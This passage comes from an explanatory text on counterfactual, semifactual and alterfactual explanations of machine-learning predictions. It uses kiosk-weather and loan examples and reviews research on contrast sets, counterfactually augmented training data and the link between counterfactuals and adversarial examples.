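Naming alternatives in the input can also show how far one feature can compensate for a change in another, which a negation leaves out. On the kiosk's hot, cloudy day, "had it not been hot, the kiosk would have been quiet" is true whichever temperature replaces hot. But a mild, sunny day is busy, because going from hot to mild subtracts two points and going from cloudy to sunny adds two. A cold, sunny day is quiet, so sunshine can make up for a drop to mild but not for a drop to cold.

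No change to the temperature alone could reveal this trade-off, and neither could a change to the sky alone. To see why, compare the kiosk model with a simpler rule that predicts "busy" only if it is hot and not rainy:

| Day | Kiosk model | Simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, cloudy (original) | Busy | Busy |
| Mild, cloudy | Quiet | Quiet |
| Cold, cloudy | Quiet | Quiet |
| Hot, rainy | Quiet | Quiet |
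| Hot, sunny | Busy | Busy |
| Mild, sunny | Busy | Quiet |

The simpler rule and the model agree on the original hot, cloudy day and on every day that differs from it in one feature. The rule requires heat, and all the one-feature counterfactuals for that day are consistent with this requirement. The rule and the model disagree about only one of the nine possible days, the mild, sunny one.

But someone who knew only that the model predicts the kiosk will stay busy on a mild, sunny day might conclude that temperature doesn't matter. They would see the trade-off if they also knew that the model predicts a quiet day when it is mild and cloudy.

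White and d'Avila Garcez (2020) make a similar point about loans in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*. In their example, a bank rejects Mr Jones, who earns $32,000. He would have got the loan with a salary of $35,000, or with $33,000 and more than five years in his job. Together, these counterfactuals indicate that a longer employment record can make up for $2,000 of salary. They don't show whether a longer record would help at other salaries, and White and d'Avila Garcez point out that it might matter only below $34,000.

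Their system, CLEAR, therefore adds an equation. It first changes each feature separately until the prediction changes, and records how far the feature had to move for each target class, as in the last two columns of the weather table. It then fits the equation to about 200 inputs between the original and the nearest parts of the boundary. The equation can include terms for combinations of features, such as salary and years employed. Finally, CLEAR uses the equation to estimate the recorded distances and reports the errors.

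On five datasets, these equations were on average over 40% more faithful to the model than those of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear equation around the input. White and d'Avila Garcez defined faithfulness by the accuracy of the distances. This favours CLEAR, because it uses the distances to improve its equations, while LIME doesn't try to estimate them. But anyone who wants to know how far a feature can change before the prediction changes needs accurate distances.

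### Changes that leave the prediction the same

The mild, sunny day is a semifactual for the hot, cloudy one. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that no formal definition of a semifactual is universally accepted. Some researchers require the change to bring the input closer to the boundary, while others accept any input with the same prediction.

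Under the broader definition, many semifactuals are trivial. If a day of 33 degrees is busy, it is no surprise that a day of 32.9 degrees is too. Semifactuals are usually more informative when the change is large, while counterfactuals are usually more informative when it is small. Aryal and Keane note in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) that most methods look for the largest change to one key feature that leaves the prediction the same. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. The semifactual is that he would have got the loan even if he had asked for $65,000, though the bank would have refused him at $70,000.

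Together, these two statements place the boundary between $65,000 and $70,000 for someone with Mark's credit score. From the semifactual alone, Mark might think he could borrow a million dollars, and from the counterfactual alone, he couldn't rule out that the bank would have refused him $21,000.

If the model is linear, the semifactual also holds for every amount between $20,000 and $65,000, because the region for each class is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The regions of a decision tree or neural network may not be convex, so such a model might approve $20,000 and $65,000 but refuse $40,000.

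Semifactuals and counterfactuals can contradict each other because they describe the same boundary. In *NOMATTERXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2025) illustrate both with an applicant who gets a loan on an income of $100,000. Their semifactual is that $80,000 would also have been enough, and their counterfactual is that $99,000 would not. Each is a fair example of its kind, but a model that consistently favours higher incomes could not produce both.

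A reader of a semifactual will naturally ask what kept the prediction the same. For Mark, it was his credit score. Even if the kiosk's hot, sunny day had been mild, the kiosk would still have been busy because it was sunny. Aryal and Keane's method tries to identify the feature that kept the prediction the same by moving gradually from the original input to the semifactual and measuring how much each feature contributes to the prediction along the way. As the loan amount rises, its contribution to approval falls and the credit score's contribution rises, although the score stays at 550.

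The kiosk example shows how a feature can become more important without changing. The sun adds three points on both the hot, sunny day and the mild, sunny day. Replacing it with clouds would leave the kiosk busy on the hot day but make it quiet on the mild day, when the total is too low without those points.

Aryal and Keane found this seesaw pattern in 89% of about 10,000 semifactuals, which they had selected as the best results of eight earlier methods on seven datasets. In a user study, people preferred explanations that named the second feature, though this doesn't show that they understood the model better. The method changes one key feature and keeps the others close to their original values. It suits the hot, sunny day but would probably miss the trade-off on the hot, cloudy day, when the sky also has to change.

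### Features that make no difference

A prediction can also stay the same because the changed feature is irrelevant. *Alterfactual Explanations* (Mertes, Karle and colleagues, 2022) proposed explanations that show this. An applicant who learns that a bank's model would have approved them if their income were higher knows that income matters, but can't rule out that skin colour matters too. An alterfactual explanation would tell them that the decision would have been the same whatever their skin colour.

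One of their examples happens to use temperature and weather. An imaginary model predicts whether a cactus will survive, and only the temperature affects its prediction. A counterfactual explanation changes the temperature, and an alterfactual one changes the weather. Formally, an alterfactual *a* is the input farthest from the original *x* that has the same prediction and the same distance to the boundary *B*:

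$$\max_a\, d(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(a) = M(x), \;\; d(a, B) = d(x, B)$$

On a graph, the input moves parallel to the boundary rather than towards it.

This formula doesn't quite capture irrelevance. On the kiosk's hot, cloudy day, changing hot to mild is enough to make the kiosk quiet. The mild, sunny day is still predicted to be busy and is also one change away from a quiet day, and no other busy day differs more from the original. It therefore satisfies the formula, even though temperature and sky both matter. Two relevant changes that cancel out move an input parallel to the boundary, just as an irrelevant change does. To show that a feature is irrelevant, one has to change it while keeping the others fixed.

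One changed value may not be enough to show that a feature is irrelevant. According to *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), which generates alterfactuals for image classifiers, an irrelevant feature can take any value, and the explanation should change it as much as possible to show this. But suppose a model predicts that a kiosk will be quiet below 15 °C and above 38 °C. Changing the temperature from 5 °C to 42 °C would leave the prediction at "quiet", even though the prediction depends on temperature.

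A feature can also be irrelevant for some inputs but not others. In their user study, Mertes and colleagues told 113 people about an imaginary AI that detects forged documents. It classified documents of up to 50 words as forged and those of more than 150 as authentic. It classified those in between as authentic only if the parchment was dark. Colour therefore made no difference for a document of 300 words but determined the result for one of 100. An alterfactual showing that colour was irrelevant for the longer document would be true, but a reader would be wrong to apply it to the shorter one. The alterfactuals still improved participants' understanding of the system, and they conveyed different aspects of it than counterfactuals did.

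An alterfactual for text needs a named alternative for each word it changes. Nguyen and colleagues' program ranks the words in a text by how much the prediction changes when each is removed. Starting with the least important, it replaces words with opposites or other members of the same category, such as "rock" for "jazz". It takes the replacements from ConceptNet, a database of related concepts, or from ChatGPT. It keeps a replacement if the predicted class stays the same, its probability changes by at most five percentage points, and the new text is similar enough to the old one.

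The program found an alterfactual for 68% to 96% of texts, depending on the dataset, the classifier and the source of the words. Deleting unimportant words worked more often, for at least 95% of texts, but left sentences less natural and further from the original meaning. These success rates don't show that the classifiers were fair, because the program looks for words that hardly matter.

Testing for bias requires choosing in advance which words to change. When Nguyen and colleagues changed only gendered words, classifiers that were more gender-biased by a separate measure kept the same decision less often, with a correlation of about −0.7. They also told people how often each of two classifiers had kept the same decision, then asked which was less biased. People chose correctly more often than chance for all three pairs tested. But the participants were comparing two percentages, so this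 doesn't show that anyone can judge bias from a single alterfactual.

### Alternatives for testing and training models

Researchers have used sets of alternatives to test language models as well as to explain them. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) argued in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that ordinary test questions can hide a badly placed boundary, because a model can learn the habits of the people who wrote the dataset and still score well on test questions written the same way.

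Their remedy was to have experts make small changes to test questions, usually ones that changed the correct answer. One task was to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For a true sentence about two similarly coloured dogs, the experts changed "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", or "similarly" to "differently", and each change made the sentence false. The original and its variants form a contrast set. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every member right. Most examples took one to three minutes to write.

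The table shows some of the results, in percentages, for models that were at or near the best of their time:

| Task | Original test | Changed examples | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| True or false sentences about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
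| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The changed examples weren't simply harder, since the researchers' own scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four tasks where they tested themselves. In the last task, a model might have to recognise that "with great urgency" describes "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency", while "with local US commanders" describes "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders". The low consistency suggests that the model had a fixed preference for one of the two words and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase. A single example can't expose such a preference, because the model will be right whenever the preference happens to fit.

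These models are long outdated, but the method still distinguishes two boundaries that are easy to confuse. A counterfactual explanation locates the model's own boundary, while a contrast set samples the correct one. The experts wrote their contrast sets without trying to make a particular model fail.

Others used edited examples as training data, in the hope that a model would learn which differences matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that the lesson could be too narrow. They used the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with examples that crowdworkers had minimally edited to change the correct answer. They sorted the edits by type, much as Polyjuice does, and trained a model on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary examples. The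 columns show its accuracy on three types of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Insertions | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced words or insertions improved performance on the same type of edit but reduced it on the others. Training on replaced phrases transferred better, probably because this broad category overlaps with the rest. Joshi and He explain the failures with a pair of examples in which children are either "eating" or "drinking". Only the verb distinguishes the two answers, so a model that learned from this pair alone would ignore everything else, including whether there are two children or three. They prove for a simple linear model that editing only some of the reliable features can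 be worse than editing none. Under their assumptions, this happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

In a second experiment, with yes/no questions about a passage, training on edits that changed a negation helped less than training on edits that replaced words. Training with negations raised accuracy on other negations from 62.6% to 72.9%, but lowered it slightly on replaced words and phrases. Training with replaced words raised accuracy on all five types of edit. In the sentence task, however, training with replaced words had transferred poorly to other types of edit, so naming an alternative doesn't guarantee broader improvement.

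Crowdworkers often turned a sentence into a contradiction by adding a negation, so a model trained on their edits relied more on words like "not" to predict contradictions. On sentences that contained a negation but weren't contradictions, its accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary training.

When Joshi and He added more types of edits while holding the number of examples at 1,400, accuracy on a different collection of sentences rose. But adding more edits of the usual kind did not keep helping, and *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had already found that such edits were no better than the same amount of ordinary data.

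*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a program to rewrite film reviews more freely than earlier work had. A classifier trained on the results did better on most other kinds of text than one trained on people's edits. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that 20,892 generated examples made a model better at matching images with captions, even on the kind of data it was originally trained for. Freer rewriting is less suitable for explanation because it changes several conditions at once.

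### A few points on a long boundary

Each counterfactual is evidence about one place on the boundary. Mayne and colleagues could map a language model's entire boundary because their datasets were small, but a dataset with ten features of ten values each would have ten billion possible combinations. Across 50 wordings of one task, the model's predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, where a counterfactual may be true under one wording and false under another.

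A counterfactual may also be far past the boundary. Mayne and colleagues found that when the prompt didn't ask for small changes, o3's counterfactuals overshot the boundary by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the range of possible inputs in the three datasets. Such a counterfactual shows only that the boundary is somewhere between it and the original input.

Further tests can refute a description of the boundary but not prove it. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because experts can't label every input near the original. Someone who believed the simpler rule for the kiosk could test all four days that differ from the hot, cloudy day in a single feature and find no error. A guarantee over a whole region requires the formal methods described under "Explanations for features with more than two values".

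### Many correct counterfactuals

Even a complete map of the boundary wouldn't determine which counterfactual to report. In the weather example, moving slightly past any point on the line where hot and sunny tie gives "sunny", as long as rainy doesn't beat them there. From (3, 1), the nearest such point is (2, 2), at a distance of 1.41, but reaching it changes both warmth and brightness. Reaching (1, 1) or (3, 3) changes only one measurement, but each is 2 away. An explainer here has to choose between the smallest distance and the fewest changed features.

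*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) describes this conflict and several others. A counterfactual might also need to resemble real data, or change only what the user can change. Most methods combine such criteria into a single objective and return one answer, and Laugel and colleagues found that developers rarely justify how they combined them. Laugel and colleagues favour offering several different counterfactuals, since a program seldom knows what a user needs.

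Smyth and Keane give the example of an AI reviewer that rejects a research paper. It might have accepted the paper if the writing had been clearer and the evaluation had used more datasets, or if the paper had treated related work better and explained its main algorithm more clearly. Both counterfactuals can be true, and an author who sees only one may not realise that there was another way to get the paper accepted.

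### Inputs that nobody would encounter

Some correct counterfactuals describe inputs that could never occur. Smyth and Keane mention a house that would sell for more if it had 2.32 bedrooms. To avoid this, their method uses only values found in real data. It looks for pairs of cases in different classes that differ in no more than two or three features, and copies the difference to the case that needs explaining. Using many such pairs instead of only the nearest one, they found a suitable counterfactual for more than 80% of cases in each of ten datasets.

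An alternative can combine values that each occur in the data but never occur together. Weather records include 35 °C days and snowy days, for example, but no snowy days at 35 °C. A model will still make a prediction for such a day, and the decision boundary may pass close to it. A counterfactual based on that day would describe the model correctly, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will do with real weather.

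With images, the nearest counterfactual may be indistinguishable from the original. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the changes that DeepFool found averaged 0.19% of the size of the image, comparing their lengths as vectors of pixel values. Computer scientists call such an altered input an adversarial example, because an attacker could use it to fool the model. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that searching for an adversarial example is formally the same as searching for a counterfactual explanation. Yet a slight change to thousands of pixels doesn't explain a decision the way "had your income been £45,000" does.

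Wachter and colleagues had noticed the similarity between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and offered two ways to distinguish them. They argued that work on adversarial examples used unsuitable distance functions, which spread tiny changes over many variables, and that the altered images weren't "possible worlds" because they didn't come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both arguments. Other researchers had changed a network's label by altering a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible change but explains nothing. Adversarial images also still fool networks after someone prints and photographs them, so they can occur in the real world.

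They answer that the changed features must mean something to people, as income and age do but the redness of one pixel doesn't. Gardner and colleagues instead consider whether the correct label changes. An adversarial example changes the model's prediction while the correct label stays the same, whereas an edit in a contrast set usually changes the correct label. The two tests can disagree. If a loan decision depends on an applicant's race, the counterfactual that reveals this changes a meaningful feature but not the correct decision.

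The boundary between "whale" and "turtle" passes very close to the photograph of the whale, and a counterfactual with the outcome "not whale" correctly measures that distance. Repainting the whale as a turtle changes the image much more to get the same label, but people can see what changed.
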